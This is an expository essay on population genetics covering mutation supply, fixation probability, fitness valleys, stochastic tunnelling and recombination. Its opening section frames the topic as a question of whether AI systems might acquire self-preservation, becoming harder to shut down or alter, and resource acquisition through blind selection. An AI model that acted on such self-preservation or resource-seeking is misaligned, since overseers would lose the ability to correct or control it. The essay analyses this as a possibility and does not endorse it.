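# Population size, generations and mutation supply as limits on blind selection

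## What selection needs, and how long one useful mutation takes

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more descendants become more common in a population. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed it in 1858, and it explains how organisms acquire traits that look designed although nobody designed them. Viruses, for example, have no brains or aims, yet their lineages acquire changes that let them escape immune systems and resist drugs. These changes begin as copying errors, and the lineages that carry them outlast lineages without them.

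If a virus can acquire such traits without wanting anything, perhaps an artificial intelligence (AI) system could too. The two traits that matter most here are self-preservation and resource acquisition. Self-preservation is behaviour that makes a system harder to shut down, alter or replace. Resource acquisition is behaviour that brings a system more of what it runs on, such as computing power, money or access to other machines. Both seem useful to a system whatever its task, so they are candidates for convergent traits, which separate lineages acquire because they help a lineage persist or spread under many conditions.

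Selection can only keep traits that variation has already produced, however useful a new trait would be. Its results therefore depend on how many individuals vary, how often a useful variant arises among them and how many generations pass. Population geneticists began to calculate these effects in the 1920s, starting with the fate of a single useful mutation.

### Variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction

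In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin wrote perhaps the most cited statement of what natural selection requires. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents who contribute more to later generations have offspring who do so too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Lewontin later changed the third requirement so that offspring need only inherit the trait. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) shows why the change is an improvement. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, height runs in families, and height makes no difference to reproduction in the next generation. The population has become taller even though nobody has inherited a reproductive advantage. The usual requirements are therefore variation, inheritance and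 differences in reproduction.

Even when all three are present, selection changes a population only if the parents who leave more offspring also pass the trait on to them. The philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out that a trait can go with having many offspring, and offspring can on average resemble their parents in that trait, without any change in the population. This happens when the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose offspring do not take after them.

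A difference in how fast individuals reproduce also counts as a difference in reproduction. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Counting offspring per individual shows no difference, yet type A doubles daily while type B grows by a factor of about 1.4 a day. After ten days, A has multiplied 1,024-fold and B 32-fold. A difference in death rates alone is a more doubtful case. If disease kills more of one type than of another and no survivor reproduces, the mix of types has changed, but Godfrey-Smith is largely content to call this only part of evolution by natural selection.

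Selection sorts variants but does not make them, and none of its three requirements specifies where they come from. The standard mathematical models, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, use separate quantities for the rate at which new variants arise and the advantage each one has. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück demonstrated this separation in bacteria in 1943. They grew many small cultures separately, exposed each to a virus that kills bacteria, and counted the survivors. The counts varied enormously, because in a few cultures a resistant mutant had arisen early by chance and left many descendants before the virus was added. If the virus had caused the resistance, the counts would have been similar.

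Some accounts of evolution by natural selection require variation to be random, but Godfrey-Smith's does not. On his account, selection can also act on variation that already leans towards what is useful, though it then explains less of the result. He also attaches no theoretical importance to the distinction between natural selection and the artificial selection that breeders practise. The waiting times calculated below apply to blind selection, which is the differential survival and copying of variants that arose without regard to what would be useful. Directed variation comes from a process that already tends towards improvement, such as an engineer's redesign or a gradient (the computed direction in which to adjust a model's numbers to reduce its error). Such a process can reach a useful variant far sooner.

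### Population size, mutation rate and drift

N is the population size, and U is the mutation rate, the chance per individual per generation of a new mutation of the relevant kind. Their product NU is the mutation supply, the number of such mutations that appear in the whole population each generation. The selection coefficient s is a variant's proportional advantage in reproduction over the prevailing type. With s = 0.01, the variant leaves 101 offspring for every 100 that the prevailing type leaves. A generation is the time from one round of reproduction to the next, which may be minutes for a bacterium or decades for a human.

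Chance also changes how common a variant is, since some individuals leave many offspring and others none for reasons unrelated to their traits. This is genetic drift, and it is strongest in small populations. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, relates that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher estimated that a population of N individuals loses 1/(4N) of its variation to drift each generation. The error came to light when Sewall Wright obtained 1/(2N), twice Fisher's rate. At Wright's rate, drift alone halves the variation in a population of ten within about 14 generations, but takes about 1.4 million generations to do so in a population of a million. Fisher thought that most species numbered in the millions and that drift therefore hardly affected their variability.

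A population's effective size can be far smaller than its head count. The effective size is the size of an idealised, steady population that would show as much drift as the real one. Suppose a population numbers a million for nine generations, falls to 100 in the tenth, then recovers at once and repeats the cycle. Drift in each generation is proportional to one divided by the population's size, so the effective size is calculated by averaging those fractions and inverting the result. The single generation of 100 outweighs the other nine together in that average. The effective size is therefore about 1,000, although a census would usually find a million. Such crashes, called bottlenecks, also occur in pathogens when a few particles or cells start a new infection.

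### Most useful mutations disappear

A useful mutation starts out in one individual. That individual may die without leaving offspring, and the mutation is then lost, however large the population. Fisher's 1922 paper was the first to treat this problem with what is now called a branching process, in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring, independently of the rest. He assumed that this number follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when a large number of offspring each have a small chance of coming from a given parent. A mutation with a 10 percent advantage, which is very large by biological standards, still has a one-in-three chance of vanishing in its first generation. A neutral mutation, one with no advantage or disadvantage, has about a 2 percent chance of lasting 100 generations, but those that last number about 50 copies on average by then.

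In 1927 J.B.S. Haldane found the chance that a lineage escapes loss for good. The reasoning is short. Call this chance p, and let the mutant leave 1 + s offspring on average. Its lineage dies out only if the lineage of every one of its offspring dies out, which for a Poisson number of offspring gives

1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p).

When s is small, p is small too. Expanding the exponential and dropping the smallest terms leaves sp ≈ p²/2, so p ≈ 2s. A mutation with a 1 percent advantage has about a 2 percent chance of lasting. For a 10 percent advantage, the full equation gives just under 18 percent. Charlesworth remarks that students are often surprised that such a mutation disappears about 80 percent of the time.

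Simulations support Haldane's formula. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* simulated a single favourable variant in a population of 250,000 until it took over or vanished, 200,000 times for each value of s. The results matched the formula for small s but fell below it for larger s, as they must, because a probability cannot exceed one.

The factor of 2 depends on how much the number of offspring varies between individuals. In *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021) prove for a broad family of models that a good mutation's chance of spreading is 2s divided by the variance in offspring number. The higher the variance, the more often a good mutation is lost by chance. Fisher's Poisson assumption has a variance of 1 and yields 2s. In *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage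 on Positive Selection*, Desai and the physicist Daniel Fisher use a model with a variance of 2 and so obtain s; they cite a value near 2.8s for cells that reproduce by splitting in two. These differences change waiting times by a factor of less than three, whereas differences in population size change them by factors of thousands.

Geneticists call a mutation established once it is common enough that chance is unlikely to remove it. Desai and Fisher place this point at about 1/s copies. If each copy independently has Haldane's 2s chance of founding a lasting lineage, the chance that all n copies fail is about e^(−2sn). For s = 0.01, the chance of losing them all is 98 percent with one copy, 13 percent with 100 copies and a quarter of one percent with 300. An established mutation can still be very rare, since 100 copies in a population of a billion is one in ten million.

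Early loss also affects which mutation a population ends up with. When several mutations would solve the same problem, which one survives depends on chance, so separate populations under the same pressure may adapt through different genes. Charlesworth gives the example of human resistance to malaria, which several populations have acquired through independent genetic changes. These separate lineages reached the same result by different routes, as a convergent trait requires, but they are weaker evidence about traits that help under many conditions, because they all faced the same disease.

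### The waiting time for one useful mutation

The pieces now combine. New mutants arise at a rate of NU per generation, and each establishes with probability of about 2s. Mutants that will establish therefore appear at a rate of 2NUs per generation, and the average wait for one is

1/(2NUs) generations.

In the model of Desai and Fisher, where the chance is s, the wait is 1/(NUs).

Current research uses the same scheme. The simulations in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* first draw a random waiting time until the next useful mutation appears, at a rate of N times the useful mutation rate, and then calculate the mutation's advantage and its chance of taking over. If the mutation fails, time has passed but the population hasn't changed, and such failures account for most of the waiting time in the formula.

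After establishment comes the spread. While the variant is rare its numbers grow by a factor of about e^s per generation, so it climbs from 1/s copies to a population of N in

ln(Ns)/s generations,

where ln is the natural logarithm. At the end of this period the variant makes up a large part of the population. Fixation in the strict sense, when every individual carries it, takes about twice as long, as Desai and Fisher note, because the old type dwindles about as gradually as the new one rose. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* puts the time to fixation at roughly ln(N)/s. For the cases below these estimates lie within a factor of two or so of one another.

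Suppose one particular mutation would be useful, arises at a rate of U = 10⁻⁹, and has an advantage of s = 0.01. This mutation rate is realistic for a change at a single DNA position in many cellular organisms.

| Population size N | New mutants per generation (NU) | Average wait for one that establishes, in generations | Time to spread, in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.00001 | 5,000,000 | 460 |
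| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 50,000 | 920 |
| 4 × 10⁷ | 0.04 | 1,250 | 1,290 |
| 10⁹ | 1 | 50 | 1,600 |

In the population of ten thousand, the mutation occurs once in 100,000 generations and must occur 50 times on average before one copy survives, which takes 5 million generations. The spread afterwards takes less than a hundredth of one percent of the total time. In the population of a billion, the mutation occurs every generation and one copy establishes within about 50 generations, but its lineage then needs about 1,600 more to become common. The two periods are about equal in a population of 40 million, and below that size the wait for a surviving copy is the longer one.

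Population size affects the wait much more than the spread. Doubling N halves the wait but lengthens the spread by only about 70 generations when s = 0.01, because the variant has to double one more time. Going from ten thousand individuals to a billion cuts the wait by a factor of 100,000 and makes the spread about three and a half times as long. Once mutations are plentiful, further population growth does almost nothing to speed up a single mutation, and the calendar time depends on the length of a generation. With one generation a day, the change takes about four and a half years in the population of a billion and nearly 14,000 years in the population of ten thousand. With one generation a year, it takes more than sixteen centuries even in the population of a billion.

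Stronger selection helps in both situations, but it cannot act on a mutation until it appears. Raising s from 0.01 to 0.1 shortens the wait in the population of ten thousand from 5 million generations to roughly half a million. At most, a larger advantage could guarantee that the first mutant survives, and the average wait would still be 1/(NU), or 100,000 generations for this population.

These waits are averages, and actual waits vary widely. The right mutation has the same chance of arising in every generation, so if the average wait is 5 million generations, about one population in twenty will have it within 260,000 generations, and another one in twenty will still lack it after 15 million. A single early success is therefore poor evidence that such mutations usually arise quickly.

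The last row of the table needs a qualification. According to Desai and Fisher, one mutation arises and spreads before the next establishes only when NU is much smaller than 1/ln(Ns). In the population of a billion, NU is 1 and 1/ln(Ns) is about 0.06. About 30 further mutants would establish while the first was still spreading. If they all carry the same mutation, they rise together and the trait becomes common somewhat sooner. If they carry different useful mutations and the organisms do not exchange genes, the lineages compete, and the time any one mutation takes also depends on the others. The formula also covers only mutations that help by themselves. Where an advantage needs several mutations together, the wait can be far longer, although a second mutation sometimes arises while carriers of the first are still rare, which geneticists call stochastic tunnelling.

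### Advantages smaller than 1/N

Haldane's formula cannot hold for every advantage, because it puts a neutral mutation's chance of taking over at zero, and neutral mutations do sometimes take over. If all N individuals reproduce equally well, drift eventually leaves a population descended entirely from one of them. Each has a 1/N chance of being that ancestor, so a new neutral mutation, which starts in one individual, reaches fixation with probability 1/N.

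A formula due to the geneticist Motoo Kimura covers the neutral case and the useful one together. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* gives it for the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model in which each new generation is a random draw from the one before:

chance of fixation = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

When Ns is large, the denominator is close to 1 and the result is close to Haldane's 2s. As s approaches zero, the result approaches 1/N.

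In a population of ten thousand, 1/N is 0.0001. A mutation with s = 0.01 is about 200 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one. With s = 0.001 it is 20 times as likely, with s = 0.0001 only 2.3 times, and with s = 0.00001, a tenth of 1/N, 1.1 times. A mutation that is harmful by that same amount is 0.9 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one. Drift therefore fixes such slightly useful and slightly harmful mutations at nearly the same rate, and selection has almost no effect on which accumulate.

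The change from one situation to the other is gradual and happens where s is around 1/N. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* sets out the mathematical results on either side of this threshold. If the population size stays constant while s shrinks towards zero, the chance of fixation is 1/N plus an amount proportional to s, so an advantage far below 1/N adds almost nothing to the effect of drift. Haldane's formula holds for advantages that shrink as populations grow, as long as they shrink distinctly more slowly than 1/N. A very small advantage can therefore matter in a very large population. For example, s = 0.00001 makes almost no difference among ten thousand individuals, but among a billion it is ten thousand times the threshold.

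The threshold limits how far selection can perfect a trait. Most mutations with any effect do harm, so a lineage that copies its genes more accurately gains an indirect advantage. Each further gain in accuracy prevents fewer harmful mutations than the last, so it brings a smaller benefit. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* describes how, in a finite population, the chance that a more accurate variant takes over declines to the neutral value of 1/N, at which point selection stops improving accuracy. The biologist Michael Lynch named this limit the drift barrier. In larger populations, selection can improve accuracy further before reaching it.

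In real populations, the threshold and the waiting time both depend on the effective size. *The Effect of Post-Reproductive Lifespan on the Fixation Probability of Beneficial Mutations* starts from a basic model in which a useful mutation's chance of fixation is proportional to s times the effective size divided by the head count. A larger head count produces more mutants but reduces each one's chance proportionally, so the head count cancels out of the waiting time. The population that crashes from a million to 100 every tenth generation has an effective size of about 1,000. Selection in it has little influence on advantages much below one in a thousand, whereas a steady population of a million would respond to advantages of a few in a million. For the mutation in the table, which has a 1 percent advantage, the crashes raise the average wait from 50,000 generations to about 50 million.

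## Adaptations that need several mutations: waiting times and fitness valleys

Some mutations are useful only in combination. For example, a cell may gain a new signalling pathway only after one mutation changes the signalling molecule and another changes its receptor. A pathogen may need several mutations to escape its host's immune system, and one laboratory population of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* needed more than one to evolve the ability to feed on citrate. Selection does not favour the individual mutations until the combination is complete, so the waiting time for a single useful mutation does not apply.

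Biologists picture such cases as a fitness landscape, in which similar genetic types lie close together and height stands for reproductive success. To reach the useful combination, the population must cross a plateau if the incomplete combinations are neutral, or a fitness valley if they are harmful. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* gives the example of two letters that pair up in an RNA molecule. Changing either letter alone does harm, but a matching change to the other repairs it. The double mutant in that example is only as good as the original, whereas the calculations here concern double mutants that are better.

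### Two ways across

A population that does not exchange genes can acquire such a combination in two ways. In sequential fixation, drift carries the first mutation to the whole population, and the second mutation arises afterwards. In stochastic tunnelling, the first mutation stays rare, but one of its carriers acquires the second before the lineage dies out, and the double mutants then take over. Small populations mostly acquire the combination by sequential fixation, because drift is strong in them. Large populations produce many single mutants but almost never fix them, so they mostly acquire it by tunnelling.

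Some biologists use the second term more narrowly. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* reserves it for cases in which both mutations arise in the same generation. Tunnelling is fast enough to matter because the second mutation can arise some generations after the first, which is much more likely than both arising in the same generation.

### The chance that a single mutant succeeds

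Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long both routes take. In their model, N individuals reproduce without exchanging genes. The first mutation arises at rate μ₀ per individual per generation, and its carriers acquire the second at rate μ₁. The double mutant has advantage s and escapes early loss with a probability of about s, as in Desai and Fisher's model. The mutations must occur in a fixed order and do not reverse.

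On a fitness plateau, a single mutant is neutral, and the lineage it founds grows and shrinks by chance. Most of these lineages die out within a few generations, but about one in T lasts for T generations. The average number of living descendants, counting extinct lineages as zero, stays at one, so the lineages that survive to generation T must have about T members on average. Ronald Fisher's figures for neutral mutations fit this pattern, apart from a factor of two that arises because he assumed less variation in the number of offspring.

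A lineage that grows to about T members over T generations contains about T² individuals in total. Each of them is an opportunity for the second mutation, which occurs with probability μ₁ and establishes with probability s. The lineage therefore produces about μ₁sT² successful double mutants on average. This number reaches one when T is about 1/√(μ₁s), so a lineage that lasts this long will probably succeed. The chance that a single mutant founds such a lineage is 1/T, which gives

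p₁ ≈ √(μ₁s).

Shorter-lived lineages are far more numerous but add little to the chance of success. Lineages that last about T generations contribute (1/T) × μ₁sT² = μ₁sT. This contribution increases with T, so most successes come from a few exceptionally large lineages.

With μ₁ = 10⁻⁸ and s = 0.01, μ₁s is 10⁻¹⁰ and its square root is 10⁻⁵. About one neutral mutant in 100,000 founds a lineage that lasts 100,000 generations and grows to about 100,000 members. Such a lineage provides 10 billion opportunities for the second mutation, each with a one-in-10-billion chance of producing a double mutant that establishes.

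The argument changes if the single mutant has a disadvantage of δ. Selection has little effect on its lineage while the lineage is small, but almost never lets it grow much beyond 1/δ members. About a fraction δ of the lineages reach that size. Each of these contains about 1/δ² individuals in total and succeeds with probability μ₁s/δ². Multiplying the two gives

p₁ ≈ μ₁s/δ.

One formula covers plateaus, valleys and the cases in between:

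p₁ ≈ (√(δ² + 4μ₁s) − δ)/2.

The disadvantage starts to matter when δ is around 2√(μ₁s), or 0.00002 in the example. A single mutant with a disadvantage of 0.00001 still succeeds about 60 percent as often as a neutral one. In a population of a million, that disadvantage is ten times the 1/N threshold, so selection would almost always prevent the mutation from fixing. The mutation can still lead to the double mutant, because the second mutation often arises before selection removes the first.

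If the first mutation has a slight advantage, below √(μ₁s), the second mutation also usually arises before selection has made a difference, and the wait is about the same as for a plateau. There is therefore no sharp line between adaptations that need two mutations and those in which each mutation helps a little.

### How the wait depends on population size

Single mutants appear at a rate of Nμ₀ per generation, and a fraction p₁ of them succeed. The average wait is therefore about

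1/(Nμ₀p₁) generations.

If both mutations arise at a rate of 10⁻⁸, s is 0.01 and the population is one million, a new single mutant appears once in 100 generations. On a plateau, one in 100,000 of these mutants succeeds, so the wait is about 10 million generations, or about 27,000 years at one generation a day. In a valley with δ = 0.01, one in 100 million succeeds, so the wait is about 10 billion generations, or about 27 million years. A mutation that gave the same advantage by itself would take 10,000 generations, or 27 years, to establish.

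The formula for tunnelling across a plateau holds when N is well above 1/√(μ₁s), here 100,000. In a smaller population, a neutral lineage is more likely to take over the whole population before the second mutation arises. New single mutants appear at a rate of Nμ₀, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation, so N cancels and the wait for fixation is about 1/μ₀, or 100 million generations. The wait for a successful second mutation adds to this, but is shorter unless the population is very small.

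The formula also stops applying above N = 1/μ₀, here 100 million. Above that size, new single mutants appear every generation and many of their lineages coexist. The average wait to cross a plateau becomes √(π/(2Nμ₀μ₁s)), so a hundredfold increase in population shortens it only tenfold. In valleys, the wait remains inversely proportional to N. In extremely large populations, double mutants appear almost immediately, and the wait is mostly the time they need to multiply.

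A population is more likely to cross a valley by tunnelling when N exceeds about ln(δ²/(μ₁s))/δ, which is only 1,400 in this example. Smaller populations are more likely to fix the harmful mutation by drift.

| Population size N | One useful mutation | Plateau, two mutations | Valley with δ = 0.01, two mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10 million | 110 million | 220 billion |
| 10⁴ | 1 million | 100 million | 1 trillion |
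| 10⁶ | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 10⁹ | 10 | 40,000 | 10 million |

These are the average numbers of generations until the useful type becomes established, not counting the time it then takes to spread. For the valley, the wait is longer in the population of ten thousand than in the population of a thousand, because selection against the first mutation is more effective in the larger population and mutation supply is still low. The longest wait, several trillion generations, occurs at a population size of about 1,400.

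Weissman and colleagues compared their formulas with 500 computer simulations for each setting. The two agreed closely across most population sizes, mutation rates and fitness disadvantages. Near the point where one single mutant appears per generation, the formulas were accurate only to within about 30 percent.

Very early successes are rarer than these averages suggest. When the average wait is 10 million generations, the chance of crossing the plateau within the first 10,000 is about one in 20,000, whereas a constant rate would give one in 1,000. A single mutant needs time to build a large lineage, so over short periods the chance of crossing grows with the square of the time. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, point out that the chance of an early crossing matters when a species consists of many separate populations, since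 the first one to cross may colonise the others.

A successful valley crossing usually takes a long time to begin but is quick once it does. With δ = 0.01, a harmful lineage rarely lasts much longer than 100 generations, so the second mutation must follow the first within about that time. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) uses this fact to study valleys in an environment that alternates between phases. If the intermediate types do badly in every phase, the whole crossing happens within one phase, and the crossing rate can be calculated for each phase separately. The rate is much harder to calculate if an intermediate type does badly on average but can grow for a while in some phases.

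### Three or more mutations

For longer combinations, the calculation starts at the last mutation and works backwards. Let p_k be the chance that an individual with k of the K mutations has descendants who complete the set and establish. An individual with all K mutations succeeds with probability s. For each earlier step,

p_k ≈ √(μ_k p_{k+1}) if carriers of k mutations are close to neutral,

p_k ≈ μ_k p_{k+1}/δ_k if they are clearly at a disadvantage.

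Here μ_k is the rate at which carriers of k mutations acquire the next one, and δ_k is their disadvantage. In the two-mutation case, p₂ = s and the recursion gives the two earlier results.

Each further step in a valley multiplies the wait by δ/μ, which is a million when δ = 0.01 and μ = 10⁻⁸. For a population of a million and a final advantage of 0.01, the average waits in generations are:

| Mutations needed | Plateau | Valley with δ = 0.01 at every intermediate step |
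|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| 4 | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 10²² |

At one generation a day, crossing the three-mutation valley takes about 27 trillion years, roughly 2,000 times the age of the universe. Crossing the plateau takes far less time. Tunneling through all three mutations requires more than 3 million individuals, so in a population of a million the first neutral mutation usually fixes, after about 100 million generations. The population then tunnels through the other two in about 10 million more. A fourth mutation adds another 100 million generations.

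Larger populations can tunnel through all three. Among ten million individuals, crossing the two-mutation plateau takes about a million generations, and crossing the three-mutation plateau takes about 32 million. The third mutation makes the wait (s/μ)^(1/4), or 32, times as long, far less than the factor of 100 million that each mutation's one-in-100-million chance of occurring in a given individual might suggest.

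This happens because the few lineages that succeed are so large. *A waiting time problem arising from the study of multi-stage carcinogenesis* (Durrett, Schmidt and Schweinsberg, 2009) gives an example with a population of 100,000 cells, in which a cell needs three mutations to turn cancerous. The mutation rates are 10⁻⁶ for the first, 10⁻⁵ for the second and 10⁻⁴ for the third. The third mutation becomes likely once a lineage of double mutants reaches about 100 cells. About 100 double mutants must arise before one of their lineages grows that large. This requires about 10 million births among the single mutants, and a single-mutant lineage provides that many if it reaches about 3,200 cells. The average wait until a cell carries all three mutations is about 32,000 generations.

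Durrett and colleagues also prove the waiting-time formula for any fixed number of neutral steps, where earlier work had relied partly on approximations. The proof requires that single mutants arise rarely and that the population is large enough for the last mutation to appear before the first one fixes. The formula gives the time until one cell first has the full combination, not necessarily the time until that cell's descendants become established.

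### A change of binding sites in fruit flies and humans

Transcription factors are proteins that help turn genes on or off by attaching to short stretches of DNA called binding sites. In *Waiting for two mutations*, Durrett and Schmidt (2008) applied the two-mutation theory to these sites and asked how long a population waits for one mutation that disables a site and a second that creates another nearby.

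They assumed a well-mixed population of constant size N, in which each member carries two copies of the DNA, so 2N copies can mutate. Each DNA letter mutates with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per generation. A binding site has ten letters, and the protein attaches only if all ten match. Any change to the old site disables it, so the first mutation has a rate of u₁ = 10⁻⁷. A stretch of DNA that already matches the target in nine letters can become the new site, but only one of the three possible changes to the mismatched letter completes the match, so the second mutation has a rate of u₂ = 3.3 × 10⁻⁹.

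Their first theorem applies when 2N is well above 1/√u₂ and well below 1/u₁, and when the first mutation is neutral. The average wait until both mutations first occur together is then

1/(2Nu₁√u₂) generations.

If the pair has a probability β of spreading to the whole population, the wait for a pair that does spread is longer by a factor of 1/√β. The factor is smaller than 1/β because a large lineage of single mutants can produce the second mutation many times. The second theorem covers smaller populations, in which the first mutation fixes before the second arises and the wait is about 1/u₁. A third theorem covers populations near the boundary, where both routes contribute, and a fourth covers a harmful first mutation. The results agree with those of Weissman and colleagues where the two overlap.

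For fruit flies, Durrett and Schmidt used an effective population size of 2.5 million and ten generations a year. Their first theorem gives a waiting time of 34,600 generations, or 3,460 years. But 2N is half of 1/u₁, and the two values are too close for the theorem to be accurate. A simulation with a smaller population and similar ratios suggested adding about 25 percent, which raises the estimate to 4,325 years.

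These figures apply if the second mutation is so useful that it almost always spreads. If its advantage is one in 10,000, the wait rises to about 400,000 years, and if it is neutral, to about 9 million years. The fruit-fly estimate varies about 2,000-fold with the benefit of the second mutation alone. A disadvantage of one in 10,000 for the first mutation would roughly double the wait.

The same calculation for humans, with an effective population size of 10,000 and a generation of 25 years, gives 8.66 million generations, or 216 million years. The whole difference from the flies' 3,460 years arises because the human effective population is 250 times smaller and human generations are 250 times longer. The human population is too close to the theorem's lower limit on population size, because some first mutations fix before the second arises. Durrett and Schmidt therefore simulated the human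 case 10,000 times with the actual parameters and found an average of 6.46 million generations, or 162 million years. Both figures cover only the time until the pair first appears in one individual, not the time it would take to spread. They had earlier estimated that a single mutation creates a new human binding site in about 60,000 years on average, a shorter wait because many stretches of DNA already nearly match.

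Comparisons between species fit the estimate for flies. Four species of fruit fly use the same stretch of DNA to control the gene *even-skipped*, and the gene's activity is much the same in all four, but individual binding sites have appeared or disappeared in particular species. Binding sites can therefore change within the time since the species separated, but the comparisons don't establish that any of the changes happened by tunnelling, since some of the mutations may have been useful by themselves.

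The model's weakest assumption is probably that the population is constant in size and well mixed. Fruit-fly numbers rise and fall sharply with the seasons. Large summer populations produce more mutations, and winter bottlenecks give the first mutation a better chance of fixing. In a species divided into separate groups, the first mutation can also fix in one group before the second arises there. Durrett and Schmidt expect both effects to shorten the wait. Their estimates also concern one pair of mutations chosen in advance, a restriction central to their dispute with the biochemist Michael Behe over the limits of evolution.

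### Competition from easier improvements

A population may acquire a simpler improvement before it crosses a fitness valley. In *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, Ochs and Desai (2015) studied a population that could improve in two ways. One mutation gives an immediate advantage. A different pair of mutations gives a larger advantage, but the first of the pair is neutral or harmful. The two improvements do not work together, so only one can take over. Ochs and Desai calculated the chance that the pair takes over and checked it against 1,000 simulations for each setting.

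That chance is lowest at intermediate population sizes. In a very small population, drift fixes a neutral or slightly harmful mutation almost as readily as a useful one, so the first step towards the better combination has a fair chance of being fixed. As the population grows, selection favours the immediate improvement more reliably, and the chance of crossing falls. In a very large population, the immediate improvement appears early but takes many generations to spread. Meanwhile, the remaining individuals of the original type keep producing single mutants, some of which acquire the second mutation. The double mutants can then overtake the simpler improvement because their advantage is larger.

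Ochs and Desai's formulas show how large the effect can be. In one of their simulated settings, the immediate improvement arises at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and each mutation of the pair at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose the immediate improvement gives an advantage of 5 percent, the pair gives 7 percent, and the intermediate is neutral. At those rates, the pair wins about 81 percent of the time in a population of ten, 49 percent in a population of 100 and 29 percent in a population of 250, but more than 99 percent in a population of a million.

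The chance starts to rise only at population sizes above the one where tunnelling becomes possible. A larger population produces more single mutants, but it also produces the immediate improvement sooner. As the improved type spreads, fewer individuals of the original type remain to produce single mutants, and any that arise are at a growing disadvantage to the rest of the population.

At mutation rates typical of cellular organisms, the recovery needs enormous populations. Suppose one mutation gives an immediate advantage of 1 percent, a pair of other mutations gives 2 percent, and each of the three arises at a rate of 10⁻⁸. The pair has an even chance of prevailing over the single mutation only in a population of about 200 billion if the intermediate, which carries one mutation of the pair, is neutral. If the intermediate has a 1 percent disadvantage, the population must exceed a trillion.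 Smaller populations will usually take the immediate improvement, even if it allows no further improvement. The result depends strongly on how many improvements of each kind are available, which biologists rarely know.

### Recombination can help or hinder

In the cases discussed so far, both mutations had to occur in one line of descent. Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, removes that requirement because a carrier of one mutation and a carrier of the other can have offspring with both. But it can also separate the mutations again. While double mutants are rare, they nearly always mate with individuals that have neither mutation, and some of their offspring inherit only one.

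The balance depends on the recombination rate r, the chance per generation that recombination separates two genes. It ranges from zero to 0.5, the value for genes on different chromosomes. Weissman and colleagues found in 2010 that recombination usually shortens the wait most when r is about half of s. If r is well above s, recombination breaks up double mutants faster than selection can multiply them.

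Recombination helps little on a plateau, where large lineages of single mutants already make tunnelling fairly easy. In a population of 100,000 with nearly neutral single mutants, the best recombination rate only halved the wait. The effect was larger in a population of 100 million where single mutants had a disadvantage of 0.00005 and double mutants had an advantage of 0.05. There the best rate made the wait about 20 times shorter than without recombination, while the wait was about 200 times longer for genes on different chromosomes.

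Frequent recombination can make a deep valley practically impassable. Double mutants then increase only when both mutations are common enough to come together often, at a frequency of about δ/s each. If each mutation alone reduces fitness by δ = 0.001 and the two together raise it by s = 0.05, this threshold is 2 percent, or 20,000 copies in a population of a million. A lineage with this disadvantage rarely exceeds 1,000 copies. The wait grows roughly as e^(Nδ²/s), where N is the population size. This factor is about 500 million for a million individuals and about 10⁸⁷ for ten million, whereas without recombination the larger population would cross the valley sooner.

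Other models show the same pattern. *FFPopSim* (2012), which describes a program for simulating large populations, includes a valley in which four mutations give a 1 percent benefit, but only in combination. Crossing it became essentially impossible once the total recombination rate exceeded that benefit. *Exploring the effect of sex on an empirical fitness landscape* (2008) simulated populations on a landscape based on measurements. Recombination generally made it harder to leave a local peak, a genotype that no single mutation can improve, but at low mutation rates a carefully chosen amount of recombination slightly sped up the escape.

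Weissman and colleagues criticise a 2010 analysis by Michael Lynch for treating success through a second mutation and success through recombination as independent events. Both are more likely the longer the lineage of single mutants survives, so they are correlated. Weissman and colleagues also reject Lynch's conclusion that frequent recombination greatly lengthens the wait in large populations even when single mutants are neutral. In their model, the wait is about the same as without recombination.

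Genetic differences elsewhere in the genome also affect valley crossing. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* describes a model of HIV by Richard Neher and Boris Shraiman. In that model, harmful intermediates fixed more often and tunnelling was faster when recombination was rare and individuals differed greatly in fitness. In the paper's own simulations of genetically identical cells, chance differences in how well the cells grew also made valleys easier to cross, provided that the differences lasted for several generations.

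## How many routes lead to a trait: target size and the dispute over prespecified mutations

Durrett and Schmidt calculated a wait of 162 million years in humans for one particular pair of mutations at one place in the genome. But survival usually depends on a function, such as turning on a gene or removing a drug from a cell, that several different mutations may provide. A trait's target size is the number of different mutations or routes that would produce it.

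If m separate routes lead to a trait and each would take T generations on average, their rates add up and the first one succeeds after about T/m generations. Routes of unequal difficulty combine in the same way:

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + … + 1/T_m.

When several routes lead to a trait, the easiest one largely determines the wait. If one route takes 1,000 generations on average and another takes a million, the average wait until either succeeds is 999 generations. For humans, having 27 equally good pairs of mutations instead of one would reduce the wait from 162 million years to 6 million, roughly the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated.

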